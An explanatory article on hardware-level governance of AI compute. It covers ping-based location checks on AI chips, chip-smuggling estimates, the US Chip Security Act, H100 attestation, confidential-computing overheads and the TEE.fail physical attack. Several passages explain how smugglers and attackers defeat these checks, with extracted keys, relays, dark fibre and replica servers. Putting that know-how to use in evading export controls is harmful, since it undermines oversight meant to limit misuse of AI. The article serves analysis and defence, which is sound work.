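# Hardware-level governance of AI compute as a defence against misuse

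## What AI compute is and how AI systems are misused

Hardware-level governance of AI compute limits how artificial intelligence can be used by placing controls in the chips that run it, in their firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) or in the buildings that house them. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Most of today's safeguards are in software. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor their customers' accounts, but somebody who holds a copy of the model can switch those safeguards off. Hardware-level proposals try to put the controls where they are harder to reach. Some use features that commercial chips already have, many have not been built, and no agreed framework connects them.

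### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for AI work in data centres. The usual example is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. It descends from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010. During training, a model learns from a large body of data. This produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running a model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference.

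Training a frontier AI model takes far more chips than running a single copy of it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest AI clusters as tens of thousands of chips connected by fast networking. One example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips. Most AI compute still goes to inference, or running finished models, because so many people use them at once. The difference matters for misuse because a stolen copy of a frontier model can be run on hardware that is much easier to hide than the cluster needed to train it.

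The argument for governing chips instead of data or code is that chips are physical objects. A large cluster is detectable because it needs an industrial building, a heavy power supply and cooling. Chips are excludable, since a user must own or rent them and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. They are also countable, and each has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues add that very few firms make them. When they wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on lithography machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. By contrast, a published algorithm or dataset can be copied at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

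The argument has limits, and Sastry and colleagues concede most of them. A data centre could be hidden underground or inside another industrial site, and finding it does not reveal which models run there. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires. Sastry and colleagues also concede that compute governance works less well on small deployments, especially where the weights are easy to get. This limit matters most here because misuse may need only a small deployment.

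### Five routes to misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) defines malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Automated hacking, help with designing a biological weapon and mass surveillance all qualify. For hardware-level control, the kind of harm matters less than how the person obtained the model, because that determines whose chips do the computing. People obtain models in five main ways.

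1. A customer asks a hosted model for harmful help. The model runs on the provider's chips, and the provider can slow the customer down, forbid abuse in its terms and close the account.
2. Someone steals the weights. The thief may be an outsider or a member of staff. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, also count attempts to replicate a model by querying it through its public interface.
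3. Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Changing a model's behaviour in this way takes far less compute than training it did.
4. A barred group buys, smuggles or rents chips. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security, recounts how one smuggler reportedly moved 2,400 AI chips to China. Working through a Malaysian shell company, the smuggler bought them from a reseller, housed them for a while in a data centre in Malaysia, where inspectors would take them for a legitimate purchase, and then sent them on.
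5. An insider at an authorised operator abuses access. Brundage and colleagues warned that concentrating AI services in a few organisations raises this danger, including abuse that the organisation itself approves.

The routes overlap. A thief with stolen weights (route 2) still needs chips and may buy them from a smuggler (route 4). When a customer or an insider abuses a hosted model (routes 1 and 5), the chips are in the right place, belong to the right company and are doing the kind of work they were bought for, so a check on location or ownership would find nothing wrong. Altered open-weight models (route 3) are even harder to control because the weights are already widely available. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) nevertheless argues for moving safeguards into chips because software restrictions are insufficient and restrictions on distribution are counterproductive. It concedes that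 older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees.

### Trust built into hardware

An iPhone runs only software that Apple has approved. When the phone starts, a small part of the chip checks the digital signature on the first piece of software. Only the holder of a secret key can produce this signature, but anyone can verify it. If the signature is valid, that piece of software loads and checks the next one. Otherwise, the process stops. Every other security check depends on this small part of the chip, which holds the keys and is called the root of trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a similar arrangement on the H100, where Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at manufacture and the start-up sequence verifies signed firmware.

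A phone runs these checks for its own protection. Attestation lets someone elsewhere see the result, in a signed statement from the chip about its identity or the code it is running. According to CNAS, Google already uses such hardware to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change. With one, a company could in principle prove to a regulator what a chip had run without handing over its code or data. Reuel and colleagues caution that these environments are new on AI chips and have had little independent testing, and that tests on ordinary processors have found numerous potential weaknesses.

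All of this assumes the hardware is intact, but a chip's owner can take it apart. Tamper-evident hardware shows afterwards that someone interfered with it, like the seal on a medicine bottle. Tamper-proof hardware prevents the interference. Some designs fall between the two and respond to an intrusion by deleting their secrets or destroying themselves.

Ansari argues that a treaty need only ensure that attacks on chips leave traces for inspectors to find, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works with nuclear material. In this account, commercial firms dodging a rule will mostly look for flaws in software and firmware, which existing techniques can in principle close. Well-funded groups outside government can physically attack some chips. State laboratories can do much more to a single chip, but repeating the work on thousands is implausible, so the more serious threat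 from states is sabotage in the supply chain. Relying on traces seems right for states that have agreed to inspection, but it is less useful against smugglers, who do not expect inspectors and lose little by leaving traces.

A government can also use the same components against the user. CNAS cites the Clipper chip as a cautionary example. This US National Security Agency device supposedly increased security but had a built-in back door to private data.

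### What a framework would have to do

A full framework for governing compute would have five functions. It would locate chips, so that diverted shipments can be detected. It would prove what work the chips have done, by attestation or some other means. It would permit or refuse work, for example through an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip slows down or stops. It would isolate dangerous systems, in the extreme case with an air gap, meaning that the system has no network connection to the outside world. Finally, after an abuse, it would quickly return the machines to a state known to be uncompromised, using a copy the attacker cannot reach. A system that allows this is restorable, in the ordinary sense of the word.

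These functions address different routes to misuse. Location checks target smuggling, and isolation makes model weights harder to steal. Proof and permission could address more routes, but only if someone can specify which computations to forbid. It is easier to specify a training run of a given size than a harmful answer, because the chip does much the same arithmetic whether or not the answer is harmful.

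### From 2018 to 2026

Brundage and colleagues discussed hardware-level governance early, as one of many ideas in a 2018 report. They asked whether AI chips could include features to "prevent copying, restrict access, facilitate activity audits". For example, a chip could prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original, which would control the number of copies. They thought secure AI chips had better prospects than secure computers in general, because AI was already moving to specialised chips. But they noted that secure processors cost significantly more, that to their knowledge nobody had developed any for AI, and that a manufacturer could undermine the security of its own product. They separately proposed monitoring the world's computing hardware, by analogy with fissile material.

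The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, it asked for technical proposals and suggested that chips with hardware that could limit the training of large, potentially dangerous models might be exempt from the controls. In the same month, October 2023, a presidential order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations; the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari points out that the order and the Act both relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Hardware that could check these figures would fill that gap.

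By 2024, scattered suggestions for governing compute had grown into a field. Sastry and colleagues sorted the uses of compute in governance into visibility (knowing who builds and uses what), allocation (steering who gets chips) and enforcement, though they disagreed widely about which measures were desirable. At the end of that year, CNAS judged country-level location checks ready to implement immediately and called for research funding for nearly everything else. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips.

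How much of this chipmakers could already build is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, has since said that Nvidia staff privately told him they could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the only source for the claim is Foster, who has an interest in the bill. Controls that restrict a chip, rather than just locate it, are less developed. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals. Their own method for slowing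 a chip while it runs exists in simulation.

### Twenty mechanisms and their readiness

Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, wrote the fullest survey of the field in April 2026. Ansari complains that policy writers invoke "kill switches" and "on-chip metering" without asking whether anyone can build them. The survey takes 20 mechanisms from the literature of 2022 to 2026 and sorts them by purpose into monitoring, which detects what compute is doing; verification, which proves that a claim about it is true; and enforcement, which constrains or penalises those who break the rules.

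Ansari then rated each mechanism on a four-point scale adapted from the nine technology readiness levels. "Currently deployable" (levels 7 to 9) means that working prototypes or production systems exist. "Near-term" (4 to 6) means that the mechanism still needs engineering but no basic research. "Requires R&D" (2 and 3) covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" (1) covers concepts with no clear path to a product. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Several mechanisms appear more than once below because an easy version is ready sooner than a hard one.

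| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud billing and usage records; recognising AI workloads at cooperative providers; coarse power monitoring; trade-data analysis | Physical inspection | Refusal of service by cloud providers; export controls; reporting of large training runs; limits on chipmaking equipment |
| Near-term | Recognising disguised workloads; AI-specific power monitoring; customer identity checks; software-based location checks; chip registries | Attestation with existing commercial features | External limits on cluster size; broader supply-chain controls |
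| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; tamper-resistant location hardware | Workload attestation in trusted execution environments; proof of training; claims certified by a guarantee processor (a second processor that checks, and can restrict, the AI chip); attestation that withstands state attackers | Off-switches inside the chip; remote disablement; licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Networking limits on the chip; remote disablement, for political reasons |

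Ansari finds that the tools needed for a treaty between rivals are generally less developed than those needed for domestic regulation. A government regulating companies on its own territory can manage with usage records, identity checks and refusal of service, most of which already exist. A treaty between rivals needs on-chip counting, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches, which all still require research. However, the core of Ansari's treaty scheme also includes physical inspection and supply-chain controls, which are usable now or soon.

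The billing records, inspectors and export law in the top row of the table are ways of governing people who own hardware. They make the field look more mature than its distinctive part, which is limits enforced by the chip itself. Nothing in the top row is a limit of that kind.

Time is the other difficulty. Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Work begun in 2026 would therefore take effect between late 2031 and 2034. The leverage to make manufacturers adopt such designs depends on how few manufacturers there are, and Ansari expects it to erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Those dates are scenarios rather than well-supported forecasts, but they leave little room for delay.

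Ansari acknowledges that the ratings come from one author's reading of published work, without a panel of experts, and that they leave out cost, power consumption and manufacturing complexity. Chip companies may also be further along than their publications show. Foster's account of Nvidia, if accurate, is an example.

A larger gap for misuse is that most of the 20 mechanisms monitor or restrict training, while a person who asks a hosted model for harmful help, or runs an altered open-weight model, does little or no training. Ansari found almost no mechanisms for governing inference in the literature. The list also includes no way to cut a data centre off from outside networks or to restore one after a break-in.

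## Checking where chips are

Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. It is meant to counter smuggling, the fourth of the five routes to misuse. It is closer to wide use than any other hardware-level control. Nvidia already supplies a version of it, and the US Congress is about to vote on a law that would require some form of it for exported AI chips.

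### The scale of smuggling

In an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains why AI chips are easy to divert. American firms design most of the chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American police have few chances to step in. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.

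Nobody knows how many chips are diverted. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures diversion in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch AI puts the total between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Tavenner cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025 alone. The two estimates need not conflict, since a newer chip can count as more than one H100.

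Feldgoise compares the trade to an iceberg and says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of it is hidden. If Epoch AI's documented cases are half of the total, the total is about 600,000. If they are a tenth, it is about 3 million, nearly twice the top of Epoch AI's range.

Nvidia's account of chip smuggling has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its large systems weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, as Carlo Caro recounts in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026).

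Some illicit supply never involves an exported American chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the chip manufacturer TSMC. Chips made to a buyer's own design would carry no American location check.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, is responsible for catching chip smugglers. It relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to overseas buyers. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in a few shipments under investigation, but a tracker in a crate can't follow the chips once someone unpacks them. Transformer's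 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that a crackdown has proved almost impossible. Location checks would help an agency in that position by giving it leads to investigate.

### Timing a signed reply

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this delay-based verification, and CSET calls it ping-based.

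1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key held in its root of trust and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the clock. It checks the signature against a record of the chip's identity, which shows which chip has answered.
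4. The server converts the time into a distance. The signal has gone out and come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance a signal covers in that time:

   distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

5. Other landmarks can repeat the test. Each one draws a circle around itself, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap.

Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so the signal can have gone at most about 900 km each way. The nearest point of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore, so the reply shows that the chip is not in mainland China without revealing its exact address. Any reply faster than about 14.7 milliseconds would show the same.

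| Round-trip time to Singapore | Farthest the chip can be, at light speed | Farthest, at the speed of light in optical fibre | Rules out mainland China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal must have used fibre |

The signal speed a verifier assumes matters, as the last row shows. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and ordinary internet traffic is slower still, because cables take indirect routes and routers queue messages. A verifier who assumed typical internet speeds could draw much smaller circles and clear more chips. However, Brass and Aarne warn that an adversary with access to dark fibre, meaning cable that carries no other traffic, could answer faster than the verifier expects and so appear closer than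 it is. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum gives a less precise limit, but one that holds whatever cable the adversary uses, because no network is faster.

A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server, which makes the chip look farther away, but nobody can make the reply arrive sooner than light could have made the trip. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply is only weak evidence of where the chip is, because it may be in China or in Malaysia behind a congested connection.

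For this reason, Brass and Aarne separate two problems. The general problem is to locate a chip that could be anywhere, and deliberate delays can distort the result. The anti-smuggling problem is only to show that a chip is outside a restricted country. They think a solution to the second problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while solutions to the first still have unresolved issues. They put the method's precision at between 10 km and 1,000 km, which is much less precise than a mobile phone's location but often enough to identify a country.

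Locating a chip by its response time is harder near China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a server there would need to receive a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out, and that includes the time the chip takes to produce its signature. Countries next to China therefore need landmarks very close to the data centres. Brass and Aarne concede that planning such a network and keeping its servers secure is not trivial.

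### Why satellite positioning does not work

GPS is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, but it has two weaknesses as a way to check where chips are. A receiver needs an unobstructed signal from several satellites, and AI chips sit in racks deep inside large buildings. The device also works out and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust both the signals and the report. Brass and Aarne estimate that faking GPS signals can cost as little as $200. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wireless routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres. They also rely on infrastructure that an adversary can manipulate, and typically require an antenna on the chip.

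They think either approach would probably be enough for a company that is very worried about getting caught, but neither would be enough for someone with a moderate incentive to cheat, such as a smuggler.

### Relays, borrowed keys and offline sites

A relay, a machine that passes messages along, can defeat the timing test only if it has the chip's key, which it needs to sign the reply itself. Without the key, a relay beside the server in Singapore would have to forward the challenge to a chip in China and wait for the reply, and that trip would add to the measured time.

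The test locates the key, so it locates the chip only if the two are inseparable. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an adversary with physical access could extract keys from a chip. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. In small-scale tests, their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but a working system would have to tell hundreds of thousands of chips apart.

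A central registry of each chip's identity, buyer and approved location makes borrowed keys less useful. A smuggler who wants to hide 1,000 chips needs 1,000 working keys, because using the same key in two places would reveal the deception. Mobile networks already do something similar when they check a phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones and refuse to connect a match. Brass and Aarne judge that a registry combined with timing would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state adversaries. They expect technically advanced adversaries to be able to manipulate the method, however, so its main value is in making smuggling more expensive.

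A high-security data centre may have an air gap that prevents its chips from responding to remote location checks, so from the outside they look like smuggled chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, suggests periodic on-site audits for such places. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems keep confirming each other's presence. This shows only that the systems are still together, not where they are, but a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid interrupting the confirmations.

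Chips also stop responding when they have failed or are waiting in a warehouse. Suppose a registry holds a million chips and 1% of them miss a monthly check for innocent reasons. BIS would have 10,000 false leads a month, far more than a small agency could pursue one at a time. It would have to look for groups instead, such as all the chips from one reseller that stop responding in the same week. Brass and Aarne expect regulators to prefer this approach anyway.

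### What it costs

In 2024 Brass and Aarne estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 30 H100s at the time, at roughly $30,000 each. This was an early estimate for a system nobody had deployed, and it is now mainly of historical interest. But the reason for the low figure still holds. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the hardware to communicate, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update.

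CSET made a fuller comparison in 2026. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Feldgoise and his colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen set four criteria for a location check: it must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then reviewed five categories of method:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which covers satellite positioning, inference from the networks a chip connects to, and the ping-based method

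Only physical inspections and the ping-based method met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four, currently either of these two.

A companion study compared the cost-effectiveness of pings and physical inspections. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, so the ranking is fairly robust to changes in the assumptions. It is also plausible, since a server can ping thousands of chips in the time an inspector takes to travel to a site. But the ranking does not show how many smuggled chips pings would catch.

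Feldgoise admits that the ping-based method has serious limitations. It would deter some smugglers by forcing them to spend money on getting round it, but he says the size of this effect is unknowable. He does not expect any form of enforcement to stop smuggling completely. The realistic aim is to find and break up large smuggling rings.

CSET concludes that a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections is probably best. The two methods cover each other's weaknesses quite well. An inspector can visit an offline site or follow up on a chip that has stopped answering pings. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British research institute BISI, notes that smugglers can pass an audit by showing inspectors non-working replica servers and sending the real ones elsewhere. An inspector could detect the replicas by asking the machines to sign a challenge, which a replica cannot do.

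### The Chip Security Act

The American bill that would require such checks lets the Commerce Department decide which methods are acceptable. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, a "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. The options include facility inspections, company statements and ping-based signals. Companies would also have to tell the department when an exported chip moves or turns up somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, according to *The Chip Security Act* by FAI, a think tank that supports the bill.

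These options differ greatly in strength. A company's own statement about where its chips are is close to the present system, in which a smuggler's shell company can lie. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also objects to the word "periodic", because an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move hardware before they arrive. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The Commerce Department could fix this by requiring random visits in its regulations, much as nuclear inspectors already work at short notice.

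The committee's text gives the department up to one year after enactment to require a mechanism on every covered chip sent to or moved within a foreign country. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and only to techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, published in May 2025, described an earlier proposal by Representative Bill Foster that would have given the department only six months to write the rules. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence.

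The bill also rules out any requirement for kill switches or geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a permitted area), as CAIS Action Fund points out. A chip that failed its location check would therefore keep working, but the failure would lead to an investigation. Switching off such chips would require an operating licence or something like it, and the dispute over backdoors is mostly about that stronger proposal.

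Industry's main objection is about feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association raised doubts in March, and trade associations have asked that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law applies. CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without deploying it. The group adds that Nvidia has described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already run on H100s. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America, Foster described the reaction of Nvidia staff he had talked to as "yeah, of course we can do this", but his account is uncorroborated.

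Nvidia's public actions are better evidence than a private remark. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring chips across data centres. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* describes the location feature as optional software that uses the chips' security functions and does not depend on GPS. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that BIS uses its records in audits. Google also already tracks its own AI chips for security, two people told Reuters.

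This shows only that a chipmaker can locate chips when the customer cooperates. Google is checking its own property, and a cloud company that installs Nvidia's tool wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but a smuggler will not install it. The harder questions are whether the check works when a chip's owner tries to defeat it, and whether anyone acts when a chip stops reporting. CSIS raised the first question about the 2025 draft, which it thought left gaps around spoofed signals and compromised secure environments. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, concluded that the proposal was not yet viable and risked doing more harm than good. The case for viability has grown since then, and its best independent support is CSET's finding that the ping-based method is secure enough to qualify under the bill. But a weak mechanism would also qualify if the Commerce Department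 accepted it.

The bill is now part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence package that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December 2026. Negotiators released the package's text late on 8 December, including the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the package was to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for a final vote. The package was not yet law as of 9 December, but Bloomberg expected it to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The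 deadlines and options above come from the March text, which the negotiators may have changed.

### Who is using the chip

A chip can pass every location check while its computing power goes to someone the export rules were meant to exclude. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes verifying where a chip is, who has access to it and what they use it for. A ping can verify only where it is. According to Crawford (2026) in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, some Chinese companies use Nvidia chips without ever taking delivery of one, by renting time on machines in other countries. Location checks don't detect this because the machines are where their owners say they are.

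The US government has had to deal with this by other means. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Congress had been considering limits on remote access since at least January, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets this as an ambition to control what happens to chips well after they ship. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are and how much computing they buy. That information is in contracts, identity checks and billing records, where a shell company can hide the real customer just as it can hide the real buyer of a chip. Nvidia says that it is applying the rule worldwide and wants Congress to give it a firmer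 legal basis.

Even a correct location may not show whether a chip is allowed to be there. The US government still allows some sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, case by case. Crawford cites a Reuters report of about 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, waiting to go to the mainland. A ping could show that those chips were in Hong Kong, but only a registry tied to export licences could show whether they were permitted there. As a step towards such a registry, CNAS (2025) recommended requiring that BIS be notified whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes hands.

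The other four routes to misuse lie outside the method altogether, since none of them requires a chip to leave its approved address.

How much location checks help against smuggling depends on how many chips the buyer needs. Losing half its supply would hurt a state that wants to train frontier models, but a group that wants to run one stolen or altered model may need only a few dozen chips. If location checks had stopped 99% of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's median estimate, about 6,600 H100-equivalents would still have got through, enough to run more than a hundred copies of such a model.

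## Proving what a chip has been used for

A chip that passes its location check may be training a prohibited model, serving an approved one, or running jobs for a customer its owner doesn't know. An outsider needs evidence about the work itself to tell these apart. That evidence can be a signed record of the software loaded on the chip, a count of its operations, the pattern of its power use and network traffic, or the result of rerunning part of the job. The usefulness of this evidence depends largely on whether the chip's owner cooperates.

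### One attestation from start to finish

A company with a valuable model may want to let someone else run it without giving them a copy. In late 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, and the startup Mithril Security built an early demonstration of how attestation could allow this. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian that leases a model to a borrower. The borrower runs the model on its own machines, inside a trusted execution environment that stops the borrower from copying the weights. The custodian receives reliable figures on how much computing the borrower does and keeps an off-switch that the borrower cannot remove.

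The demonstration ran on Intel CPUs (general-purpose processors), which are slow for AI work, and its makers said it was not ready to deploy. Nvidia's H100 offers the same kind of protection on an AI chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how its attestation operates, partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software, because Nvidia publishes few details. On an H100, the lease would go roughly like this:

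1. At manufacture, Nvidia fuses a different, permanent secret key into each chip and signs a certificate identifying the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, it accepts only firmware signed by Nvidia. It then combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which it will use to sign reports. A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
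3. The verifier, acting for the custodian, follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia. It uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case the borrower's software supplies a false one, and asks an Nvidia service whether any of the five has been withdrawn.
4. The chip signs a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings. The verifier compares them with reference values from Nvidia, and a single mismatch is a failure.
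5. The H100 can protect work only in partnership with an Intel or AMD processor that has a trusted execution environment of its own. That processor signs a separate measurement of the software it has loaded, including the program that will run the model.
6. If both reports pass, the custodian sends the key that decrypts the weights.

The usage meter and the off-switch are part of the program measured in step 5. A borrower who removed them would change the measurement and so never receive the key.

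Nvidia makes the chip's key, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that lists withdrawn certificates. An American company leasing out a model may accept this, but a Chinese treaty inspector would have to trust both Nvidia and the US government. The system is also hard for outsiders to check. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host machine, confidential mode hid almost all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values. Nvidia has not published a specification that explains these fields.

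Attestation of this kind covers what a machine loaded, not what it did afterwards. In a follow-up project, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) tried to extend it to the result of training. Their system, AICert, uses a security chip found on most server motherboards. The chip records measurements of the firmware and software as the machine starts, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. Anyone with the data can later check that its hash matches the certificate. AICert worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it.

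More recently, a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can verify a genuine machine and still end up sending its data to a malicious one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the client's connection, and none prevented the diversion. In the lease, the custodian could approve one machine and hand the key to another.

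### Protection across many chips and what it costs

Cloud companies sell trusted execution environments under the name confidential computing. A frontier model needs many chips at once, so protecting only one chip is of limited use. Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 at a time because their machine did not support more. On Nvidia's later B200 chips, the protection covers eight GPUs in one machine and encrypts the links between them. Nvidia says that its newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protection across a full rack of 72 GPUs and is in full production. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, IBM Cloud and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

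*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much confidential computing slows a machine with eight B200s by running the same jobs with it on and off.

| Work on B200 chips | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Inference on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
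| Inference on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |
| Inference with poorly configured software | 30–40% |

The calculations run at almost full speed, and nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication. Each time the CPU gives the GPU a new piece of work, the encrypted channel adds about 12 microseconds. Well-configured software bundles the work into fewer commands and keeps the GPU from waiting between steps. Encryption also takes 10–18% of the bandwidth between chips, which slows training most because the chips exchange data constantly. A 100-day training run would take about 111 to 115 days. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which a large training run also needs, so the slowdown for a whole cluster is still unknown.

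Speed is now a weak argument against using confidential computing for inference. Asad and Grunseid deliberately did not address its security, which is a harder question.

### What physical attacks have done to the guarantee

In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to a server to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD trusted execution environments. SecurityWeek reported that the stolen keys also compromised Nvidia's confidential computing, because an attacker could run AI work with no protection. The GPU relies on the processor beside it, so the attacker did not need the H100's own fused key.

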